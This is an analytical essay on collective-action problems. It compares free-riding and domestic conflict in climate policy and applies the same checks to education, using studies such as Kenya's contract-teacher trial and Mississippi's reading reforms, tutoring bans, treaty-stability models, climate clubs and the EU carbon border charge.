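Governments might also hold back because voters refuse to pay while other countries do nothing. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) examines this with surveys of at least 1,000 people in each of ten countries: the United States, Mexico, Brazil, the UK, Germany, South Africa, India, China, Japan and Indonesia. The surveys took place in October 2021, the week before the Glasgow summit. The paper studies conditional pledges, which are promises to cut emissions further if other countries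 do the same or if richer countries help pay. More than 120 countries have made such pledges under the Paris Agreement.

In the first experiment, respondents read that countries needed to cut emissions by 30 percent on average by 2030, and said how much their own country should promise. Later they read about a foreign country's pledge and answered again. The researchers set that pledge relative to each person's first answer. For someone who had said 40 percent, the pledge might be an unconditional 30, 40 or 50 percent, or 30 or 40 percent plus another 10 points if others agreed to do the same.

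Only an unconditional pledge above the person's own figure raised the cut they wanted, and only slightly. Offering the extra 10 points conditionally did not. It also made little difference whether the foreign country was one the respondent considered similar to their own. (A coding error forced the researchers to leave Germany out of this result.)

In the second experiment, participants chose which of two imaginary developing countries should receive climate aid first. Conditional pledges generally made a country less attractive unless it had also promised large cuts. Aklin and colleagues suggest that donors may read a conditional pledge as a sign that a country is not serious.

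In the third, people chose between pledges for their own country. They preferred unconditional cuts up to roughly the level they had read was necessary. At higher levels, making the last 10 points conditional on other countries acting raised support by about 5 percentage points. The EU had made a similar offer in 2010, promising a 20 percent cut regardless and 30 percent if other countries also acted. People seem willing for their country to do what they consider its share, but want other countries to act too if it is to do more.

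Aklin and colleagues conclude that the public cares less about other countries' actions than researchers commonly assume. That is mostly fair, but their first experiment contains evidence against it. Respondents tended to lower their own figure when the foreign pledge fell below it. This is mild reciprocity, the opposite of strict free-riding, in which one country's shortfall gives the others more reason to act. *The social dilemma of climate policy* likewise reports that even people worried about climate change were reluctant to support local policies if they thought people in other countries did not.

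The surveys have limits too. They recruited people online, reached only English speakers in India and gave everyone the same 30 percent benchmark, which may have shaped the answers. They also tested promises that nobody could enforce, so they cannot show how voters would respond to a treaty with inspections and penalties. And if organised industries decide climate policy, as Aklin and Mildenberger argue, the opinions of ordinary voters may not be decisive. Aklin and colleagues suggest that conditional pledges may be aimed at interest groups and officials who follow the negotiations closely.

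### Predictions and remedies

The two accounts differ in ways an analyst can check. The predictions below for free-riding come from the standard models that Kennard and Schnakenberg defend.

| | Free-riding between countries | Conflict within countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a treaty** | Each country does as much as pays for itself | Each country does what its strongest coalition wants |
| **When other countries do more** | The country does the same or less | No change, unless it alters the balance of power at home |
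| **When a government with different supporters takes office** | Little change, because the national interest is the same | Possibly a large change |
| **Attitude to other countries' cuts** | Welcomes them | Resists them if they threaten a powerful industry |
| **Who does most** | Countries that gain most from their own cuts | Countries where polluting industries are weak |
| **Main remedy** | Monitoring and penalties between states | Compensation and coalition-building within states |

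The row about changes of government is often the easiest to check. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and rejoined it once, each time after the presidency changed parties. The damage climate change does to the country did not change on those dates, so free-riding alone cannot explain the reversals.

Compensation works best when the losers are few and easy to identify. In the coal-mine example, $12 from each of the 50 million winners would cover the miners' entire loss and leave each winner $8 better off. Colgan and colleagues compare such compensation with the end of slavery. Britain's Parliament paid slave owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States failed bargaining led to civil war. The comparison suggests that paying those who profit from a harm can be effective and still seem deeply unjust.

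Parson, in *Focus Less on Collective Action, More on Delayed Benefits and Concentrated Opponents*, recommends starting reforms where fossil-fuel interests are weak and designing policies that split those interests. Parson also recommends pairing emissions cuts with immediate benefits, since voters otherwise pay now for a benefit that arrives much later. Governments could do most of this without an international agreement.

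The Paris Agreement relies mainly on a third approach. According to Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025) in *The Paris Agreement Turns 10*, its designers expected transparency, wide participation and gentle pressure from other countries to lead to deeper cooperation. They judge the results mixed, with persistent gaps in ambition and fairness. Either free riding or domestic opposition could explain these results, because the agreement has no penalties for free riders and offers little to the industries that would lose. *Global Climate Policy beyond the Paris Agreement* makes the domestic criticism, that UN climate rules pay too little attention to obstruction.

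### How both can be true

A government can be under pressure from its coal industry and also ignore the benefits that its cuts bring to foreigners. Suppose that in each of the three countries above, polluting industries are influential enough to make the government count every cost twice. Acting alone, the governments would cut 2.5, 2 and 1.5. The best treaty for governments that double-count costs would have each cut 6.

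| Total cuts by the three countries | Without a treaty | With the best treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments count costs twice** | 6 | 18 |
| **Governments count costs once** | 12 | 36 |

Overcoming the industries' influence alone raises the starting figure of 6 by 6, and a treaty alone raises it by 12. Doing both raises it by 30, more than the two separate gains combined. The sizes of these gains depend on the invented numbers, but the example shows why evidence of domestic conflict does not rule out free-riding. It also shows that a treaty between captured governments can be worth having, although it will be weak.

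Each obstacle can also make the other worse. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* argues that states fail to cooperate because fossil-fuel producers either pass the costs of climate policy on to consumers or lobby to prevent it. Free riding can in turn strengthen domestic opposition, because a steelmaker can oppose a carbon tax more persuasively when its foreign competitors pay none. If they all paid, or if the government taxed imports from countries without a similar policy, the steelmaker would have less to fear and might stop opposing the tax alongside coal mines. A coal mine would be no better off, because it loses customers whether or not foreign mines face the same rules. An international agreement can therefore help divide the domestic opposition, as Parson recommends, but the remaining opponents may still need compensation.

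Compensation raises a commitment problem. Miners who give up their jobs in return for ten years of payments have to trust governments that have not yet been elected. Paying a large part upfront, or writing the payments into law, makes the promise easier to believe. Colgan and colleagues add that polluters may still hold out for a better offer.

If a country's economy depends almost entirely on oil, there may be too few domestic winners to pay the losers. The money would then have to come from other countries, and Colgan and colleagues think large payments between states are hard to arrange. The countries that would benefit could also free-ride on one another's contributions.

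## Applying the checks to education

A country that teaches its children to read keeps most of the benefit, whatever other countries do. Free-riding between countries therefore can't explain why so many children go to school and learn so little. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which only three in ten Kenyan third-graders could read a story in English or do simple division from the second-grade syllabus. If this is a coordination problem, it must be among the country's own teachers, officials, politicians and parents. The first check is still whether anybody knows how to teach these children better.

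### Why good teaching is hard to copy

The economist Richard Nelson contrasted vaccines with reading lessons in his rules for technological fixes. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), he asked why medicine and computing had advanced so far when it was unclear whether people had become much better at educating children over the previous hundred years.

He begins his answer by distinguishing physical technologies from social ones. A physical technology specifies materials and steps, as a recipe does. A social technology is a way of dividing and coordinating work among people. Heart surgery needs both. The anaesthetist has drugs and instruments, and the team works because all its members know their own parts and the outline of everyone else's. Teaching has no equipment as powerful as the anaesthetist's, and depends mostly on the teacher's skill in managing thirty children at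 once. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning that a good teacher cannot fully put it into words.

Nelson thought that know-how advances fastest where people can vary a practice, measure reliably whether the change helped, and repeat it elsewhere. Sailors learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. They could use the discovery because lime juice is a definite substance, and a sailor told to drink it can hardly get it wrong. Nelson contrasted this with a finding from an American review of research on learning, that pupils arrive with preconceptions and may not grasp new ideas unless the teacher engages with them. The finding is true and useful, but it doesn't tell a teacher what to do in a particular lesson.

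Experiments in schools have the same difficulty. Researchers often cannot describe a method precisely enough for others to know whether they are repeating it. Results also depend on a child's classmates and home life, and lasting effects may take years to appear. Nelson reported that methods that worked in a university's laboratory school were consistently hard to reproduce outside it. He did not blame the researchers, and he thought economics had the same weakness.

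Nelson wondered whether a modest number of standard teaching methods might suit most students, even if no single method suits them all, just as a modest number of standard shoe sizes fits most people. He also warned that schools could make teaching easier to standardise by means nobody should want, such as drugging disruptive children.

### What researchers have learned since

Something like a set of standard sizes now exists for the first years of school. The Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel's *Cost-effective Approaches to Improve Global Learning* (2023) is the latest "Smart Buys" list, which ranks ways of improving learning in poorer countries by what they achieve for their cost. The Center for Global Development's *Are Aid Agencies Paying Attention to What Works in Education?* gives the three "great buys" at the top:

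- telling families about the benefits, costs and quality of schooling
- structured pedagogy, which supports teachers with materials such as detailed lesson plans, along with training and coaching
- teaching children according to what they can already do, and not according to their grade

The World Bank's brief on the panel's work, *Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel* (2025), lists early-childhood programmes in the top group instead of information for families. Both accounts include the two classroom methods.

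Structured pedagogy puts into writing much of what Nelson considered tacit. J-PAL's *Structured Teaching and Targeted Remediation to Improve Reading Skills in Ghana* describes a randomised trial in which first-grade teachers received partly scripted lessons, pupil workbooks, training and a smartphone app for coaching. Reading improved greatly within one school year, and the weakest pupils gained most. Nelson also suggested that machines might take over some of the social work of teaching, but that idea has been less successful, and the panel warns against spending on hardware alone.

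The World Bank's *New report offers evidence-based solutions to address global literacy crisis among children* (2025) announced a review of around 120 studies on reading in more than 170 languages. Ghana News Agency's *African countries urged to promote evidence-based instruction* (2025) reports that at the review's launch in Ghana, Benjamin Piper, who sits on the panel, listed six things that teachers should teach explicitly: spoken language, awareness of the sounds in words, phonics (the links between letters and sounds), fluency, comprehension and writing.

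So Nelson's pessimism now looks too broad, at least for basic reading and arithmetic, but his worry about copying still applies. The Ghanaian trial took place in low-fee private schools, so it doesn't show whether a ministry could do the same. The Centre for the Study of African Economies' *Shifting Global Education Research to Work at Scale and Improve Learning* (2026) notes that methods with strong results in small pilots can have much smaller effects when governments deliver them, and that studies often don't record what a programme cost or whether schools carried it out as planned.

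### Mississippi's reading scores

Mississippi is the best-known case of a government that seems to have managed it. In 2013 Mississippi, the poorest American state, passed a law to improve early reading. Its measures included retraining and coaching teachers, screening pupils for difficulties, and holding back third-graders who could not read well enough. *Yes, Virginia, There Was a Mississippi Miracle* (von Hippel and Hogan, 2026) reports that the state's fourth-graders gained 11 points in reading between 2013 and 2019 on NAEP, the national test that compares states. Mississippi rose from 49th place to 29th.

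The main sceptics think holding pupils back produced the gain. Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026), in *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)*, argue that if the weakest readers stay in third grade, they are missing from the fourth-grade average. *The Mississippi Miracle* (Robinson and Wainer, 2026) describes a precedent in which Houston schools raised their averages by moving weak pupils into special education, where their scores did not count.

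However, a pupil who repeats third grade normally reaches fourth grade a year later and can then be sampled. The Argument's *A lot of people are way too eager* makes this objection, and says Wainer and colleagues treated holding back 5 percent of pupils as if it removed the lowest 5 percent of scores. The dates support the objection. According to Mississippi First's *The Truth About Mississippi’s NAEP Gains*, the rule first applied to third-graders in 2015, and 2017 was the first year that pupils subject to it took the fourth-grade test. By then, those held back in 2015 had reached fourth grade.

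Repeating a year can still raise the average, since pupils who repeat are older and have had more teaching when they take the test. But the effect is small if few pupils repeat. If 5 percent of a class have repeated a year and each scores 20 points higher as a result, the average rises by 1 point.

Holding pupils back therefore probably doesn't explain most of the rise, but that doesn't prove that phonics explains it. A multi-state study reported by Chalkbeat in 2023 found that early-literacy laws raised fourth-grade reading scores by four or five points, less than half of Mississippi's gain. Some of the state's improvement came before its law was fully in force, and its mathematics scores rose by a similar amount. Von Hippel and Hogan note that some of the state's supporters also credit its investment in preschools.

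Earlier American programmes had mixed results. Von Hippel and Hogan describe Reading First, which cost up to $900 million a year and also aimed to bring teaching into line with research on reading. It improved first-graders' phonics by 6 percentile points but had no effect on third-graders' comprehension. A trial of the teacher training that Mississippi later used found no significant effect on second-graders' comprehension. KQED's *Southern States Boost Early Reading, But Gains Stall in Middle School* reports that Mississippi, Louisiana and Alabama have gained far less in eighth grade than in fourth. Schools seem to know how to teach children to sound out words, but not how to ensure that they later understand difficult texts.

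Each state could copy Mississippi without waiting for the others. By 2025, 41 states had adopted at least some of the policies that supporters of its approach recommend, but only six had adopted all of them.

### The same contract under two employers

An experiment in Kenya tested whether a government could match a charity's results. Earlier trials, including one in western Kenya, had found that teachers on short-term contracts raised test scores cheaply. These teachers earned much less than civil-service teachers and could lose their jobs if they taught badly. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for such teachers, and Bold and colleagues built a randomised trial into the programme's pilot.

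Researchers assigned 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces to three groups of 64. Each school in the first group received a contract teacher managed by the education ministry, each in the second received one managed by the charity World Vision, and those in the third received no extra teacher. The contracts were the same under both employers. Most contract teachers earned $67 a month and the rest $121, while civil-service teachers averaged $261. The researchers tested pupils in English and mathematics before and after the 17-month programme.

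Scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations when World Vision was in charge, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The rise was only 0.02 when the ministry was in charge, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This contrast is less certain than summaries of the study usually suggest, because it depends on adjusting for earlier scores. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 for World Vision and 0.12 for the ministry, and neither was statistically significant. By chance, the ministry's schools had started with somewhat better scores, so their final results overstated their pupils' progress. The adjustment is normal practice, and the result held in many other checks. But the gap of 0.16 between the two employers was significant only at the 10 percent level in the main calculation, and at the 5 percent level when the researchers compared each school with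 its own past.

The ministry hired teachers about as well as World Vision did, but it ran the programme less well. About seven in eight schools in each group found a teacher, and the ministry's recruits had more education on average. But its teachers waited three months for late pay, compared with two under World Vision, and its schools were less likely to have a monitoring visit. Pupils learned less where pay was later. If that link is causal, the extra month's delay accounts for about a third of the gap in learning between the two groups.

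The rest of the explanation is political. Four months after the trial began, and long before it had any results, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued, went on strike and demanded permanent jobs at union wages, and in September 2011 the government gave in.

The teachers in the trial were not part of that settlement. But 38 percent of those working for the ministry thought the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of those working for World Vision. Pupils of the teachers who thought so made less progress. The contract was supposed to motivate teachers through the threat of losing their jobs, but the ministry could not make that threat believable when it was about to make 18,000 similar jobs permanent. This is a commitment problem, which also undermines bargains between states. Bold and colleagues attribute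 about half of the gap to the political backlash, but call this evidence "only suggestive", since it comes from correlations and interviews with 111 teachers.

The trial also varied the terms of the programme. In one version, the ministry hired centrally and paid the higher salary, and parents and others on the school's management committee were trained to oversee the teacher. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations. The same version without the training had the worst result of all, and it was the one most like the national programme. Each version had only four schools in the ministry's group, so the exact figures mean little, but the results show why it would be wrong to conclude that governments cannot run such programmes. *Green shoots in global learning* (Kaffenberger, 2026) describes substantial gains on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, over a short period in the Philippines,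 Cambodia and Zambia.

### The World Bank's low-learning traps

The World Bank gave a more general explanation in its 2018 *World Development Report*, arguing that many school systems are stuck in "low-learning traps". Teachers, officials, politicians and suppliers depend on one another, and each has goals other than learning, such as a secure job, re-election or a profitable contract. A teacher who works harder gets little support from officials, and a minister who challenges the system makes enemies long before children's reading improves. When trust is low, each does best to leave things alone, even though many would prefer everyone to concentrate on learning. The Bank recommended measuring what children learn, acting on evidence about what works, and removing the technical and political barriers to change.

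The Bank describes the trap as an equilibrium, and part of it resembles an assurance game. A head teacher might gladly enforce attendance if the ministry paid salaries on time, and the ministry might find the money more easily if schools could show results. But the same account includes people who would not cooperate even if everybody else did. A politician who wins votes by handing out teaching jobs would lose those votes if schools hired on merit, and better information or more trust would not change that. The trap therefore includes both a coordination problem and a distributive conflict, which need different remedies.

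Steven Klees, an education scholar at the University of Maryland, rejected much of this in the Bretton Woods Project's *A critical analysis of the World Bank’s World Development Report on education*. He argued that the Bank blames teachers for conditions it helped create. For decades, he said, the Bank and the International Monetary Fund pushed governments to cut spending, and teachers' real pay fell. In his view, teachers miss school mainly because their pay is low and many need second jobs, so absence does not prove low motivation. He also called the Bank's view of politics naive and objected that it recommended expensive reforms while saying almost nothing about how to pay for them. UNESCO had estimated the shortfall in aid for schools at about $40 billion a year.

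Klees is right about the money, because a country that cannot afford teachers and books has a financing problem, however well its officials cooperate. His explanation of teacher absence fits the Kenyan evidence less well. Civil-service jobs there paid well enough to attract a long queue of qualified graduates, yet about a quarter of civil-service teachers were absent when researchers visited. Higher pay for contract teachers made no difference on average, and seemed to help only where the school committee had also learned to oversee them. Bold and colleagues add that doubling teachers' pay in Indonesia had no effect on test scores. But the damage from late pay in Kenya supports Klees's broader point that governments often make it hard for teachers to do their work.

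Donors at least appear to agree on methods. The Center for Global Development found that the share of World Bank education projects mentioning structured pedagogy or teaching by level rose from 12 percent in 2015–2019 to 68 percent in 2025. The Center acknowledges that a mention in a project document does not show that teachers have been trained to use these methods in classrooms.

### Tutoring as a race for places

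So far the obstacles have mostly been weak administration and groups with something to lose. Competition for university places is different, because families can harm one another even when schools are good.

Suppose 200 students compete for 100 places, and a place is worth 20 to each of them. Private tutoring costs 3 and puts a student ahead of any rival who has none. If nobody takes lessons, each student has an even chance of a place and can expect 10. If only one student takes them, that student is sure of a place and gets 17. If everyone takes them, each again has an even chance but has spent 3, which leaves 7. A student who then stopped would have no chance of a place. So every family pays, although all of them would be better off if none did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

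The result assumes that tutoring only changes how students rank and that all families can pay for it. If the lessons also teach something worth 4 to each student, everyone ends up with 11, and a ban would do harm. If only half of the families can pay, their 100 children take all the places and get 17 each, while the rest get nothing. A ban would give everyone 10, so the richer half would lose 7 each. The problem would then be a distributive conflict rather than a collective trap, and wealthier parents would have good reason to oppose a ban.

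China tried to stop the race in July 2021. It banned companies from tutoring pupils for profit in core subjects during the nine years of compulsory schooling, and it banned such lessons at weekends and in holidays. By early 2022, the education ministry reported that the number of tutoring centres had fallen by more than 90 percent.

But places at good high schools and universities were as scarce as before, and entrance examinations still decided who got them. Some tutors went on working secretly in private homes, at higher prices, where inspectors could detect them much less easily than in shopfronts. Within months the ministry had to forbid teachers from posing as domestic staff. In the example, if secrecy doubles the cost of tutoring to 6, a student who takes lessons while others don't still gets 14 instead of 10. Only a cost above 10 would remove the temptation, and until then a ban mainly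 excludes families that cannot afford the higher price.

South Korea also struggled to restrict private tutoring. It banned most of it in 1980, but the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000. Local authorities later set a curfew for cram schools, which was 10 p.m. in Seoul. In a 2016 study of the curfew, Hoon Choi and Álvaro Choi found no significant reduction in the time and money families spent on tutoring, and high-school students switched to other kinds of lessons. According to official figures, about four in five pupils had private lessons in 2024, and families spent 29.2 trillion won (roughly $20 billion) on them.

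Both governments restricted the lessons but did not reduce what families gain from a place at a good university. More good places, or smaller differences in pay and status between graduates of different universities, would reduce that gain. If a place were worth 5 in the example, a student who was the only one taking lessons would end up with 2 instead of 2.5, so no student would start. If every family were already paying for lessons, each would be spending 3 on an even chance of a place, which would be worth only 2.5, so they would not all keep paying.

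### Students who would pay for everyone to log off

Social media may trap students in a similar way. In a 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked how much the student would pay, or need to be paid, if the others at the same university deactivated theirs too. Some choices could have real consequences, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

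| Average for students with an account | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment needed to leave alone** | $59 | $47 |
| **Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included** | $28 | $10 |

Economists usually infer from figures like the one in the first row that users benefit from a product, because users would have to be paid to give it up. The second row suggests the opposite, because the average user would prefer that nobody at the university had TikTok, despite missing it if everyone else stayed. Students without accounts would also pay $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram, so not using the platforms did not protect them from the effects.

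Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that 64 percent of TikTok users and 48 percent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. The others benefited, so shutting down either platform would leave them worse off unless someone compensated them. Students might also feel differently about losing their accounts for good than for four weeks. Even so, this is the clearest evidence of a collective trap among the cases here, because the researchers measured what the same people wanted for themselves and for the group.

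### Which problem belongs to whom

Poor schooling is therefore several problems, and only some of them are coordination problems.

| Part of the problem | Type | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Older pupils who can sound out words but not understand difficult texts** | Technical | Research into better methods |
| **Late pay and few visits to schools** | Administrative | Working payrolls, and officials with the time and transport to make visits |
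| **Groups that gain from permanent posts or political hiring** | Distributive | Compensation, or support from those who would gain |
| **Officials and schools that each wait for the other to improve** | Coordination, of the assurance kind | Visible first steps by both |
| **Tutoring for rank, where all families can pay** | Coordination, of the prisoner's dilemma kind | A smaller prize, or limits that inspectors can enforce |
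| **Tutoring for rank, where only some can pay** | Partly distributive | Free lessons for the others, or more places |
| **Social media that most users would give up together** | Coordination | A joint rule, such as one a school sets for its own pupils |

The second and third rows matter most for basic reading and arithmetic, where the methods are best known. A government that wants to use these methods nationally should first test them with its own payroll, inspectors and unions, because a charity's success leaves those untested. Kenya had arranged such a test but hired its 18,000 teachers a year before the results came in.

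## Designing an agreement that its members will keep

A government can pass a law to get schools, unions and families to cooperate, but a treaty between countries has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member must prefer keeping it to breaking it. This is hard to achieve, as the earlier example of 100 identical countries shows. A country that acts loses *c* = 3.5 and gives a benefit of *b* = 1 to every country, including itself.

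### Why only four of a hundred countries stay in

Suppose any number of these countries can sign a treaty, and its members then decide together whether to act. If *k* members act, each gets *k* − 3.5. Three members would each lose 0.5 by acting, so they would do nothing. Four would each gain 0.5, so they would act, and the 96 outsiders would get 4 each without acting.

None of the four members will leave, because the other three would then stop acting and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. No fifth country will join either, because it already gets 4 as an outsider and would get only 1.5 as a member.

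| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Does it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | No |
| 50 | 46.5 | 49 | No |
| 100 | 96.5 | 99 | No |

A treaty with 100 members fails because the members can deter a country from leaving only by threatening to stop acting, and nobody would believe that threat. If one country left, the other 99 would each get a payoff of 95.5 by continuing to act and nothing by stopping.

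In general, the stable number of members is *c*/*b* rounded up to a whole number. Here *c*/*b* is 3.5, so the number is 4. The world gains 386 in total, 4 percent of the 9,650 that full cooperation would bring.

Barrett (1994) reached a similar conclusion with more complicated models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. The simple version comes from one of his later books, and Karp and Simon (2012) set it out in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through one of the more complicated models for ten countries that can cut pollution by any amount. Acting alone, each country cuts 40 units and gains 3,800. The stable treaty has three members, which each cut 120 units and gain 4,600, while the outsiders each still cut 40 and gain 6,200. Together the ten countries gain 57,200, compared with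 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 if they all cooperated.

Differences between countries don't help much. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), large treaties can be stable when countries differ, but only if they include countries that contribute little.

Oddly, the formula also implies that higher costs make the treaty larger. If acting cost 99.5, all 100 countries would sign, but each would gain only 0.5. If better technology cut the cost from 3.5 to 1.5, only two countries would sign, and the world's total gain would fall from 386 to 197. Further cuts would raise the total above 386 only if the cost fell below 1, when countries would act without a treaty.

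Karp and Simon object that this pessimism depends on the shape of the cost curve. Economists usually assume that the cost of each further cut rises at a steady or increasing rate. Karp and Simon show that a stable treaty can have any number of members if that rate slows over some range, and argue that this is typical when a country combines several technologies. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't settle whether real costs follow this pattern, but it does show that large treaties need penalties only under certain assumptions about costs.

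The model is too optimistic in another respect. Each of the four countries stays only because the others would stop cutting emissions if it left. Karp and Zhao (2006), in *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol*, point out that if members promised a fixed cut instead, the stable treaty would usually have no members, since each could leave without changing what the others did. Kyoto's limits were fixed cuts of this kind.

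### Making it costly to stay out

A penalty on countries that stay out can make the treaty larger. A country does better by 2.5 (*c* − *b*) if it stays out, however many others act, so any penalty above 2.5 makes joining the better choice. With a penalty of 3, the last country outside would get 96 instead of 99 by staying out, and 96.5 by joining.

This assumes that members carry out the penalty and that it costs them nothing. Suppose instead that punishing one outsider costs each of the 99 members 0.1. Once a country has stayed out, the members save money by not punishing it, and a country that expects this will not join. The ideal penalty therefore benefits those who impose it.

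The size of the penalty may also depend on how many countries impose it. Suppose each member can reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.05 by restricting trade. Fifty members can impose a penalty of 2.5, which isn't quite enough to make an outsider want to join, but 51 can impose 2.55, which is. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which countries would rather be outside if there are fewer than 51 members but would all rather be inside if there are at least 51.

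A treaty can get past the tipping point by taking effect only once 52 countries have ratified it. Ratifying early then puts a country at no disadvantage. When the treaty starts, each member faces 51 others that would penalise it for leaving, and the remaining 48 countries have good reason to join.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using tariffs as the penalty. Members would keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a flat-rate tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

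Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined the agreement at any of the carbon prices tested.

| Minimum carbon price, dollars per tonne | Tariff that captured nearly all the possible gains | Emissions cut if every region joined |
|---|---|---|
| 12.50 | 3% | 9% |
| 25 | 3% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 36% |
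| 100 | Even at 10%, some regions stayed out | 72% |

At 100 dollars, cutting emissions costs so much that most regions prefer to pay the tariff. The club is then small, so its tariff does little harm to those outside. As in the 52-country treaty, membership has a tipping point, and here the club stays below it.

In one of Nordhaus's examples, all the other rich countries have joined a club with a price of $25. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if the club had no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion if it had a 4 percent tariff. Most of the difference comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by charging tariffs on countries still outside, and this gain would disappear as they joined. The incentive would be smaller for a lone outsider, but Nordhaus estimates that a 2 percent tariff would still cost the United States $10 billion a year if every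 other region belonged to the club.

The burden would fall unevenly. South Africa's economy uses so much carbon that the country loses a lot whether it cuts emissions or pays the tariff, so it joined in only 45 percent of the versions with a tariff, compared with 88 percent for Canada. Nordhaus would excuse the poorest countries from membership until their incomes rose.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that no country retaliates. Nordhaus wants countries to amend trade law to permit these tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the countries facing the tariffs would have to accept the amendment. The United States has threatened sanctions against countries that supported a carbon charge on ships, so it would be unlikely to accept a tariff on all its exports without retaliating.

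*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) takes retaliation more seriously. A small club has little power over other countries and may provoke a trade war. The paper cites an earlier study of whether the EU and China could use sanctions to force the United States back into the Paris Agreement, which concluded that the United States might be "too big to punish".

Iverson proposes asking less of outsiders. Members set a high carbon price, and other countries avoid the tariff if their price is at least a fixed fraction of it. Members also have more reason to raise their price, because every increase raises other countries' prices too. In a club led by the United States and the EU, outsiders would charge 43 percent as much as members. The world would make 32 percent of the ideal cut in emissions, compared with 9 percent if the same two formed an ordinary club and 7 percent if no countries cooperated.

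These figures depend on an assumption about how much pressure outsiders will tolerate before they retaliate. Iverson also revised earlier results after finding a calibration error. The 32 percent is for the club that includes the United States, though the model also has stable clubs without it, in which the EU pairs with Britain or Australia. Iverson reports that in a different model, by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, a club achieves 68 percent of the ideal cut if the United States, the EU and China all commit to lead. Both clubs would rely on the United States, which is a poor choice because it has twice left the Paris Agreement.

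### Europe's border charge

The EU has come closest to trying this. It makes its own factories pay for their emissions, and since January 2026 it has also charged for the emissions from producing imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). The charge will reach its full level in 2034, as the EU withdraws the free permits that now protect its own producers.

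The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the mechanism as a way to prevent carbon leakage, where production moves to countries with weaker rules, and to promote emissions cuts worldwide. The mechanism suits the first aim better, because it makes a foreign steelmaker pay roughly what a European one pays but doesn't penalise a country for refusing to cooperate. Nordhaus expected carbon duties like this to do little to increase participation, because most emissions come from things that countries don't export.

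The charge does give other governments one incentive to price carbon themselves, which is that they keep the revenue. If the charge is 70 euros a tonne and the exporter has already paid 30 at home, the importer owes only 40, and the exporter's government keeps the other 30. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that the EU will recognise carbon prices in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, Britain and several other countries. Importers can deduct only what the producer actually paid, after any free permits or refunds. The carbon price must also apply to goods sold at home, so a government can't claim the money by taxing only its exports to Europe.

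That last condition is sensible, but it makes the incentive weak for a large economy. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for the climate research group Sandbag, Neder (2026) estimates that Chinese goods will incur charges of €1.4 billion a year once the system is complete. But the exports the system covers amount to only 0.8 percent of China's flat steel output. China would be unlikely to put a high carbon price on the other 99 percent to save money on those exports.

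China could also send Europe its cleanest products. Neder estimates that this would reduce the charges to about €300 million a year and that Chinese exporters would end up €147 million a year better off because prices in Europe would rise. If China only redirected clean steel it would have made anyway, its total emissions would not fall.

Europe is nevertheless extending the charge. On 1 December 2026 the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to apply it to 417 more products from January 2028, mostly industrial goods made largely of steel and aluminium. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that this would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. The charge is also due to extend to Norway and Iceland in 2027 (Silva, 2026, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027*), but both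 countries already belonged to the EU's carbon market, so this doesn't show that the charge attracts new members.

Resistance has been strong, but so far mostly verbal and legal. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes repeated complaints from India and South Africa that Europe acted unilaterally. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) shows how tense relations had become by November. Garg's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (2026) reports that the World Trade Organization (WTO) set up a panel in September to hear Russia's case against the charge.

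It is too early to say whether the charge will change other countries' policies. The number of carbon prices Europe recognises is weak evidence, because some, including South Korea's, existed before the charge. The evidence would be stronger if countries that sell a lot to Europe raised the carbon price their factories actually pay.

### Why Kyoto had no working penalty

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions limits for 38 countries, which were together supposed to cut emissions by about 5 percent in 2008–12. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The remaining 36 countries produced less than 20 percent of the world's emissions. They met their limits, but some had to buy permits, and others had limits that required no cuts. Russia, for example, was allowed to emit as much as it had in 1990, but its emissions in 2005 were already 29 percent lower.

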